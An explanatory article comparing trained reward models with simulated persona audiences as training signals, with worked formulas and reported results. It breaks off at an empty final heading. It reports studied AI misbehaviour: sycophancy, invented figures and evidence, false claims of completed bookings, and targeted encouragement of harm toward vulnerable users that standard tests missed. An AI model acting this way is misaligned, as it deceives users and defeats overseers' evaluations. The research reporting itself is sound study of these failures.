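# Simulated Audiences and Trained Reward Models as Training Signals for Language Models

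## What are a reward model and a simulated audience?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the text. A simulated audience is one or more language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word) prompted to react to a text as its intended readers, customers or voters would. Developers can use either one to train another language model, called the policy. The policy writes drafts, the reward model or simulated audience scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

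The reward model is the usual training signal. It is unclear whether a simulated audience could replace it, partly because few experiments have compared the two directly.

### Why open-ended writing needs an automatic scorer

A program can grade some tasks without a judge, by checking a sum against the right answer or running code to see whether it works. Other tasks can't be checked this way. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems were passable, and there was no fact to rank them by. Similarly, which version of a sales pitch, speech or summary is better depends on who is reading.

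Researchers long relied on formulas to score text. For summaries, the common one was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. A good summary that uses different words can therefore score badly. The abstract of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists ROUGE among the "rough proxies" for quality.

People judge summaries better than formulas do, but they are far too slow to score every summary during training. OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes a training run of one million episodes. In each episode, the policy summarised one text and received a score. At a minute per summary, a human scorer would need about 16,700 hours, or some eight years of full-time work. OpenAI instead collected a limited number of human judgements beforehand and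 trained a reward model on them to score the summaries.

### RLHF in three steps

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally starts with a model that can already follow instructions because its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of good answers.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better output. In one of OpenAI's Reddit posts, a 28-year-old wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. One summary asks whether he is too old, while another asks whether it is too late given that he lives in San Jose. The main attraction of this format is that a labeller can choose between the summaries in seconds without having to write a better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that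 people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. However, the label is only relative, so both outputs may be poor. Some developers also ask how strongly the labeller prefers the winner, but they commonly discard that information and keep only which output won.

The second step is to fit the reward model. Developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first output:

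$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the two gymnastics summaries score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

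Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the summary that scored 2, and 1.31 if they chose the other one. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the network. Liu and colleagues note that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, fitting the model this way is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features.

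The formula does not distinguish disagreement between readers from uncertainty within each reader. A 73% preference produces the same gap in scores whether 73 readers in 100 firmly prefer the first summary or every reader wavers but leans towards it.

The third step is to train the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes outputs with better-than-average scores more probable and the rest less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

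$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how much more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the starting model would, and is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is needed because the reward model is, in OpenAI's words, "only a proxy" for human preferences, and a policy trained too strongly against it produces bad text that scores highly, which is called over-optimisation.

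Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use the same scores. It draws n outputs from the model, scores them all and returns the top one. If four drafts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. The model does not change. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring drafts.

### One member of a simulated audience at work

These methods work with a score from any source. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and took the training signal from an audience of 20 simulated people. One commercial model, gpt-4o-mini, played all 20. Its prompt contained a different persona, a short description of a person, for each one. One persona is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas, is compassionate and courageous, and loves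 her dog. Another is Alexander, a washed-up British actor who hates being typecast. In a second version, the personas were bare demographic profiles, such as a 35-year-old rural woman with high education and a high income. El and Zou drew those attributes at random from uniform distributions, so this audience did not match any real population of customers or voters.

In a round of the sales task, the policy receives a product description, for instance of a refurbished smartwatch, and writes two one-paragraph pitches. The audience model then receives Dorothy's biography, an instruction to stay true to her experiences and worldview, and a situation in which she is shopping online, has come across two products and will buy one of them. It replies with her thoughts about the pitches and her decision. In an invented example, she might vote for the second pitch after these thoughts: "The first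 one is all sparkle. The second says somebody has checked the watch over and that I can send it back if it's no good. I'd feel safer with that one."

The same two pitches go to the other 19 personas, and in this example 13 of the 20 vote for the second pitch. El and Zou fine-tuned the policy on the majority's choice and discarded the other pitch, which amounts to rejection sampling with two drafts and the personas' vote in place of the reward model. Under this rule, a vote of 11 to 9 counts as much as a vote of 20 to 0. A developer who wanted a graded reward could use the share of votes, here 0.65, or ask each persona for a rating and average them. The vote share can also be converted into the reward model's units. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of 0.62 between the two pitches.

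The written reactions contain information that a score alone does not, and in a variant of the method El and Zou also trained the policy to predict them. Their results show that a panel can supply a usable training signal, but they did not fit a reward model for comparison, so the results don't show whether one would have supplied a better signal.

### Three choices inside one phrase

The common comparison between large language model (LLM) raters and reward models combines three choices that a developer can make separately.

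One question is whose judgement the score should reproduce. "People" is too vague an answer. OpenAI's comparisons came from about 80 paid contractors, who tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy's summaries grew to the maximum allowed length. Readers on Reddit might have wanted something else. A developer can also ask a language model to make the comparisons and fit the reward model to its answers. This method, called AI feedback, was brought to prominence by the AI company Anthropic, and it makes another model's judgement the target. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from a model have low noise and high bias. A larger sample averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. Persona prompts are hard to classify because they name people as the target, but the score includes no judgements from those people, only what the model absorbed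 about such people in its original training.

Another choice is whether to train the rater or only prompt it. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compares the two approaches using the same 8-billion-parameter model. The data came from the news site Upworthy, which showed randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. Jung and An asked the model which headline it would click, then fine-tuned it on the click records, which they call grounding it. In one test pair, a headline about a woman who says that a superhero has a mental illness drew clicks on 1.20% of its showings, while a headline asking why nobody calls Batman crazy drew clicks on 0.27%. The prompted model picked the second headline, and the grounded model correctly picked the first. Jung and An selected this pair by a rule that required the prompted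 model to be wrong, so the example doesn't measure how much grounding helps in general.

One of their training variants uses the pairwise loss given above, with the higher click rate in place of the labeller's choice. A simulator grounded in behaviour can therefore be a reward model in the mathematical sense. However, it learns from what people do rather than what they say they prefer, and the two can differ, since people may say they dislike clickbait and click on it anyway.

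Grounding also works for user simulators, models that write the user's side of a conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares a model prompted to play the user with one fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. Rating the assistant's replies is a separate job that a developer can leave to another judge, but the simulator can also do it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), some of the assistants learned from rewards that came directly from the simulator.

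The remaining choice is whether to use a generic rater or several personas. A generic rater is a single prompted model with no persona. Lambert reprints an influential prompt of this kind, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which tells the model to be an impartial judge, disregard the order and length of the two answers, and name a winner or a tie. A persona prompt instead tells the model to judge from a particular point of view. Running the generic rater 20 times makes its verdict more stable, but it does not represent readers who want different things. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) makes this distinction, treating repeated samples as coming from "one implicit viewpoint". Using 20 personas may not represent such readers either, since the same network writes all 20 answers.

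Five arrangements cover most of what developers do.

| Arrangement | Whose judgement the score reflects | Trained or prompted | Voices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on human labels | The people who made the comparisons | Trained | One score, fitted to many people's choices | OpenAI's summaries |
| Reward model on AI labels | The model that made the comparisons | Trained | One | Anthropic's AI feedback |
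| Generic rater | The prompted model | Prompted | One | The MT-Bench judge prompt |
| Persona panel | The prompted model, answering on behalf of people | Prompted | Many | El and Zou's 20 personas |
| Grounded simulator | People, through records of what they said or did | Trained | One or many | Jung and An's headline model |

A persona panel differs from a reward model trained on human labels in three ways, so if the panel does worse, the cause could be the lack of human data, the lack of a trained scorer or the way the votes were combined. Narrower comparisons are easier to interpret. Comparing a generic rater with a reward model trained on that rater's labels tests only the value of the trained scorer. Comparing a generic rater with a panel run on the same underlying model tests the value of the personas. Because there are so few direct comparisons of persona panels and reward models trained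 on human labels, most of the case for or against simulated audiences has to rest on these narrower ones.

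## What happens when a language model is trained to please a simulated audience?

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* is the clearest case so far. After training, most of the models won more votes from the simulated audience, and the one model tested on people won more votes from them too. In most tests the models also became less honest, usually by a small amount.

### Three tasks and two training methods

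The product descriptions in the sales task come from Amazon listings. In the elections task, the policy reads the biography of a candidate for Congress and writes a short campaign statement. In the social media task, it reads a news article and writes a post meant to get as many likes as possible. The instructions for all three tasks require the policy to stay faithful to the source text. The 20 personas then choose between two texts by buying, voting or liking.

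El and Zou trained two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters, and each training run fit on a single GPU.

The simpler training method is rejection fine-tuning on the majority's choice. Let $x$ be the source text, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the policy's two drafts, and $y^*$ the draft that most of the audience picked. With $\pi$ as the policy, the loss to minimise is

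$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The loss is the same one developers use to fine-tune a model on examples written by people, but here the examples are the policy's own winning drafts. Training makes every word of a winning draft more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the win. If a pitch for a watch case wins because of its friendly tone and also mentions "high-quality materials", the policy learns to use both the tone and the phrase.

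The other method, text feedback, is the variant in which the policy also learns to predict the audience's thoughts about the two drafts. If $t_k$ is what member $k$ wrote and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this extra task, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_k \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The thoughts might show, for instance, that a customer wants to know what the case is made of. But they all come from gpt-4o-mini, and El and Zou acknowledge that the policy may be learning the audience model's stylistic preferences rather than anything about customers. When they also used gpt-4o-mini as the policy, text feedback did worse than rejection fine-tuning with the biographical personas, perhaps because the model could gain little from its own feedback.

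### The gains, in simulation and with people

El and Zou measured the gains by having the audience choose between texts from the trained and untrained versions of each policy. The table gives the trained version's win rate in percentage points above 50%, the rate expected if both versions were equally good.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
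|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

The gains are modest, and Qwen barely improved at sales. Text feedback helped most with Qwen's social media posts, which beat those from rejection fine-tuning by 3.6 points in a direct comparison. The two methods were about equal in the sales task.

El and Zou then tested one of these models on people. They recruited 40 participants online and showed each of them about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. For each pair, El and Zou asked which description would make them more likely to buy the product. After two participants who failed attention checks were removed, 925 answers remained, and 520 of them (56.2%) favoured the trained model. That is 6.2 percentage points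 above an even split, compared with 5.9 points for the same model in simulation.

The data are too imprecise to establish such a close match between the simulated and human gains. If all 925 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 59%, so the true gain with people could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the simulated gain. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers come from 38 people judging 49 products and so are not independent. El and Zou's significance test treats each answer as a separate data point.

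Even so, this is important evidence in favour of simulated audiences, because people preferred the result even though the training signal contained no new human judgements. But it covers only one model on one task, and people were asked about buying rather than observed making a purchase. El and Zou did not run this kind of test for the campaign statements or the posts.

### How much less honest did the models become?

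El and Zou measured dishonesty with probes, yes-or-no questions that another model, gpt-4o, answers about each text. The sales probe tests for what would likely count as an unfair or deceptive practice in the pitch. The disinformation probe tests for any number or quantitative claim that is not in the text's source. Under this narrow definition, a true figure from elsewhere counts as disinformation, but a false claim without a number does not. The populism probe tests for charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false. Another probe, for social media, tests for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

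The next table shows the percentage of texts that each probe flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Probe | Policy | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
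| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The most striking figure in the abstract is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which reflects an increase in Qwen's rate from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about 31 more posts per thousand. For one of these posts, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. Dishonesty did not consistently rise with votes. Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though its posts became more popular, while Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose 57%, or about five more pitches per thousand, with almost no gain in votes.

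Some of the figures paired in the abstract also come from different trained models. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain came from Llama with text feedback, while both increases came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. For sales, the 6.3% gain and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing both came from Llama, but with different training methods. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model.

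Selecting the winning drafts cannot fully explain the rise in invented numbers in Qwen's social media posts. If 1.66% of its drafts during training contained an invented number and the audience chose between two drafts each time, at most about 3.3% of the winners could contain one, even if those drafts always won. The trained model reached 4.79%. One possible explanation is that the audience liked specific, vivid posts, and the model learned to be specific in general, including about things it did not know.

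#### How reliable are these rates?

El and Zou repeated the experiments with the second audience, which had only bare demographic profiles. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again for both policies under both training methods. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the first two effects are robust and the others depend on how the developer specifies the audience.

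An untrained model receives no information about the audience, so its rates should be about the same in the original experiments and the repeat. But untrained Llama's rate of disinformation on social media was 7.8% in one and 5.9% in the other, and untrained Qwen's was 1.7% and 2.7%. Something other than training moved these rates by one or two points, which is as much as training moved most of the rates in the table. Increases that appeared in every comparison therefore deserve more trust than any single figure.

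El and Zou checked the probes against 100 texts they had labelled by hand, ten positive and ten negative for each probe. Four of the probes agreed well with these labels, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.9. The probe for unsafe encouragement missed four of its ten positive examples and scored 0.75.

The misrepresentation probe raised no false alarms on ten honest pitches, but that sample is too small to rule out a low false-alarm rate. If the probe wrongly flagged just one honest pitch in 200, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.9% measured for untrained Qwen. A constant false-alarm rate would not produce a rise after training, though, because it would affect both versions of the policy equally.

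### Would the approval of real people have done the same?

A language model playing Dorothy may be easier to fool than a person. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish made-up claims because they can draw on outside knowledge, but leave training on real human feedback to future work. El and Zou also did not train a control model on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences.

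Training on human approval appears to have similar side effects. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One of their reward models came from the votes of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. People with three minutes to check each answer approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. With a reward model built for this task, acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

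El and Zou did not test a reward model fitted to people's reactions, and the closest test comes from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with language models and recorded how far their opinions moved. They fitted a reward model to 56,283 of these conversations to predict changes in belief, then used it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (best-of-n selection). For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points even though the reward model was trained on real people's changes of opinion.

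Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and that the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since a model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Qwen's invented numbers could likewise have been a by-product of learning to be specific.

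Hackenburg and colleagues also tried something close to rejection fine-tuning with a real audience, fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Persuasion did not rise significantly, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points. This complicates any simple rule that training on what persuades people makes a model dishonest. However, GPT-4o held some of the original conversations. It is more capable than the smaller Llama model, so imitating it may have improved accuracy regardless of which conversations the researchers selected.

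Reactions from users can also mislead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji from users. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, up from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%, but its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. Because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, it also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, sometimes to people who had only just said hello.

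#### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

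Tests with real users did not catch the problem. The small group who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The episode was not a controlled experiment, since the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. But it does show that replacing simulated people with real ones does not by itself prevent sycophancy.

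#### What the audience can check

Real and simulated audiences can both reward dishonesty, so it matters what they know when they judge. El and Zou's simulated customers read two pitches and picked one. Their instructions do not mention the original product listing, so a customer could not tell that the "silicone" in one pitch was invented. Participants in the human test compared pairs of descriptions in the same way.

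In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, made a choice and compared the assistant's service with an alternative. In one version, it gave this feedback right after the conversation. In the other, it first learned whether the product met its needs. The assistant trained on immediate feedback would claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not, while the one trained on delayed feedback said that none of the three did.

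They then tested both assistants on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, participants rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once participants knew what they had bought, the rating of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively.

Liang and colleagues call the immediate version RLHF, but its feedback came from a language model, so the experiment compares two simulated raters with different information, not simulated raters with human ones. That difference in information was enough to make the assistant deceptive or honest. Simulation has an advantage here because a developer can tell a simulated customer the outcome at once, whereas real customers find out about a bad purchase weeks later and may never report it. El and Zou could have shown their personas the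 product listing before the vote to test how much of the misrepresentation would remain.

### When a few users reward bad behaviour

A majority vote over 20 personas offers one protection because the policy has no information about who will read its text, whereas a chatbot often has some information about its user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what can happen in the chatbot case. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy-like conversations and requests to book a ticket.

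In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant claimed to have made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, the simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it.

The more worrying result came when Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from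 outright lies to subtler attempts to discourage the user.

The simulated users rewarded these behaviours because the researchers had prompted them to. The experiment therefore shows what a policy learns if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run experiments with real users, and argue that their result matters as long as a small minority behaves like this. That seems a reasonable assumption for a product with millions of users. For a developer designing a simulated audience, the result means that a few badly written personas could do damage that an average score would hide. The policy may do this damage by exploiting a persona's errors or by giving the persona exactly what it wants, and the two problems call for different remedies.

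### What follows from the missing reward model

None of these studies compared training on a simulated audience with training on a reward model fitted to human comparisons, using the same policy and task. El and Zou varied the policy, the task, the training method and the type of audience, but the score always came from gpt-4o-mini. We don't know whether training on a reward model fitted to a few thousand human choices between sales pitches would have produced a gain of 2 points or 15 points with people.

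El and Zou's results also can't show which signal reduces honesty more. The studies with human data measured different things (the share of claims that are accurate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, or how often a chatbot says goodbye), so their numbers can't be meaningfully compared with El and Zou's rates. The studies support only the weaker conclusion that a developer who switches from a simulated audience to a reward model fitted to human approval should not expect the problem to disappear.

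### Simulated satisfaction as a reward

Other developers have made the simulated user's satisfaction the reward in reinforcement learning. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user reports an emotion score during the conversation, and a medium-sized model becomes more empathetic by learning to raise it. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes sales agents that practise on a language model playing customers with traits such as "price-sensitive" or "skeptical". The stated reason is that training on real customers is risky and they give little feedback.

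In *PB-GRPO*, a workshop paper mostly from Amazon, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 personas for training, each with a hidden preference. One is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the assistant gives advice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 plays her for up to eight rounds of conversation. The same model, with access to her hidden preference, also rates how well the assistant has satisfied her on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rating is used as the reward.

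Their contribution is a way to handle users who want different things. The standard algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations from the same opening message and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. With only a few conversations this divisor is unreliable. If all of them happen to score between 0.70 and 0.72, dividing by the tiny spread turns trivial differences into strong training signals. Wang and colleagues instead pool the spread over all personas with the same kind of hidden preference:

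$$\hat{A}_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_{q,i}$ is the reward of conversation $i$ from opening $q$, $\mu_q$ is the average reward for that opening, $\sigma_k$ is the spread for preference group $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive result makes the assistant's replies in that conversation more likely.

On 100 new personas, the assistant reached a satisfaction score above 0.70 in 63.75% of conversations, compared with 54.63% for standard GRPO and 38.50% for a method that pools the spread over everyone. Because all three methods used the same simulated reward, the comparison can inform how developers use a simulated audience but doesn't test whether they should use one.

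Claude Sonnet 4 also simulated the users and gave the ratings in the final test, so an assistant that had only learned what this model rates highly would score well too. Wang and colleagues say they have not checked the ratings against human judgement. They did not measure honesty either, even though their assistant receives a description of each user's personality. This kind of information allowed the assistant in the therapy experiment to single out vulnerable people.

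## Does an LLM's direct rating train a model as well as a reward model does?

An LLM's direct ratings sometimes train a model as well as a reward model does. In a study from Google, people liked summaries from a policy trained on a language model's ratings about as much as summaries from a policy trained with RLHF, although the study did not compare the two directly. In newer tests, reward models do better on writing and open-ended chat, while direct ratings do about as well or better at teaching a policy to follow precise instructions. All the prompted raters in these tests are generic, so the results can help someone choose between prompting a scorer and training one, but they don't show whether personas help.

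### From Constitutional AI to RLAIF

In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its own answers to follow a written list of principles, then uses such principles to compare pairs of answers. Anthropic trained a reward model on a mix of these AI labels and human labels, and a policy trained with that reward model did better than one fine-tuned on examples alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic did not compare AI labels with human ones. They ran that comparison at Google, using the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for training on AI labels.

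Lee and colleagues chose three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model and used the largest as the labeller. To label a pair of summaries, the largest model first wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then took the probabilities that its next word would be "1" or "2", the number of the better summary. Because models tend to favour a particular position, the researchers repeated this with the order swapped and averaged the results. The largest model picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

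The average is a graded label. If it gives the first summary a probability $p$ of being better, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two summaries, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $p = 0.7$, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which means a gap $\Delta$ of about 0.85. The reward model therefore learns the labeller's confidence as well as its choice of summary. A human label sets $p$ to 1 or 0, which gives the usual RLHF loss.

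The AI labels matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs. Human labellers agree with each other on an estimated 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, but this comparison favours the model because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

#### What people thought of the two policies

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a policy. Human evaluators ranked the outputs without knowing which policy had written them. Both trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline (the policy before reinforcement learning), so Lee and colleagues also estimated win rates at equal length.

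| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI and human labels did about equally well, although the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. AI labels cost less than a tenth of the estimated price of human labels. Training a reward model on both worked no better than training it on human labels alone.

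On the harmlessness task, evaluators judged 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. This measure does not penalise empty refusals, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

The human-label policy also depended partly on AI judgement. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training and chose the final one partly by asking a language model which version wrote better outputs. More importantly for this question, both policies learned from a trained reward model, so the tie is evidence that a language model can replace human labellers, but not that a developer can do without the reward model.

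### Rating each output directly

Lee and colleagues tested that separately with a method they call direct-RLAIF. During training, a language model reads each new output and rates it from 1 to 10. For summaries, the prompt tells the model that it is an expert rater and that 1 means awful and 10 means perfect. The reward is not the single most likely rating but the mean of all ten, weighted by their probabilities:

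$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y)$$

Suppose the model gives a summary a 10% chance of a 6, a 30% chance of a 7, a 40% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9. Its score is the weighted mean, 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.7. If the chances for another summary are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, its score is 7.9. The most likely rating is 8 for both, so using that rating alone would give the policy the same reward for either summary, while the weighted mean gives the second a higher reward. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. A linear rescaling turns 7.7 and 7.9 into about 0.49 and 0.53.

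#### The staleness argument

The main argument for direct rating is that reward models become outdated during training. A reward model typically learns from pairs of outputs that the starting policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its outputs look less like those pairs, and the reward model has to score text unlike the examples it learned from. Developers can periodically collect labels on fresh outputs and refit the reward model, but this takes time. A prompted rater doesn't rely on such a set of labelled pairs, so it avoids this problem, though it may still misjudge unusual text for other reasons.

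Lee and colleagues tested direct rating with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the rater. For comparison, they had the same model label pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on those labels, so both rewards reflected the same model's judgement. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct ratings to the baseline 74% of the time, against 68% for the policy trained with the reward model. When the two policies were compared head-to-head, evaluators preferred the direct-rating policy 60% of the time, or 56% at equal summary length.

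Lee and colleagues suggest that direct rating worked better because it avoids staleness and because some of the rater's judgement gets lost when a reward model learns to imitate it. Another possible explanation is that the rater, a small model, was better at scoring single summaries, as it did for direct rating, than at comparing pairs, as it did for the reward model. Its comparisons agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time, and it was the model that picked the same position for 56% of pairs. Refitting the reward model on fresh outputs during training would have shown how much staleness mattered, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

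They also did not compare direct rating head to head with RLHF on human labels. The two can be compared only through a shared baseline, which direct rating beat 74% of the time and RLHF 73%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, direct rating would therefore win about 51% of head-to-head comparisons, or 54% using the equal-length figures. These estimates are rough, since the same calculation predicts a 57% win rate for direct rating against the small labeller's reward model, and evaluators gave it 60%. Direct rating and RLHF were probably about equally good at this task.

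On helpful replies, the policy trained with direct ratings beat the baseline 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained with RLHF. The rater and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved by learning from its own ratings.

### A modern test with one training recipe

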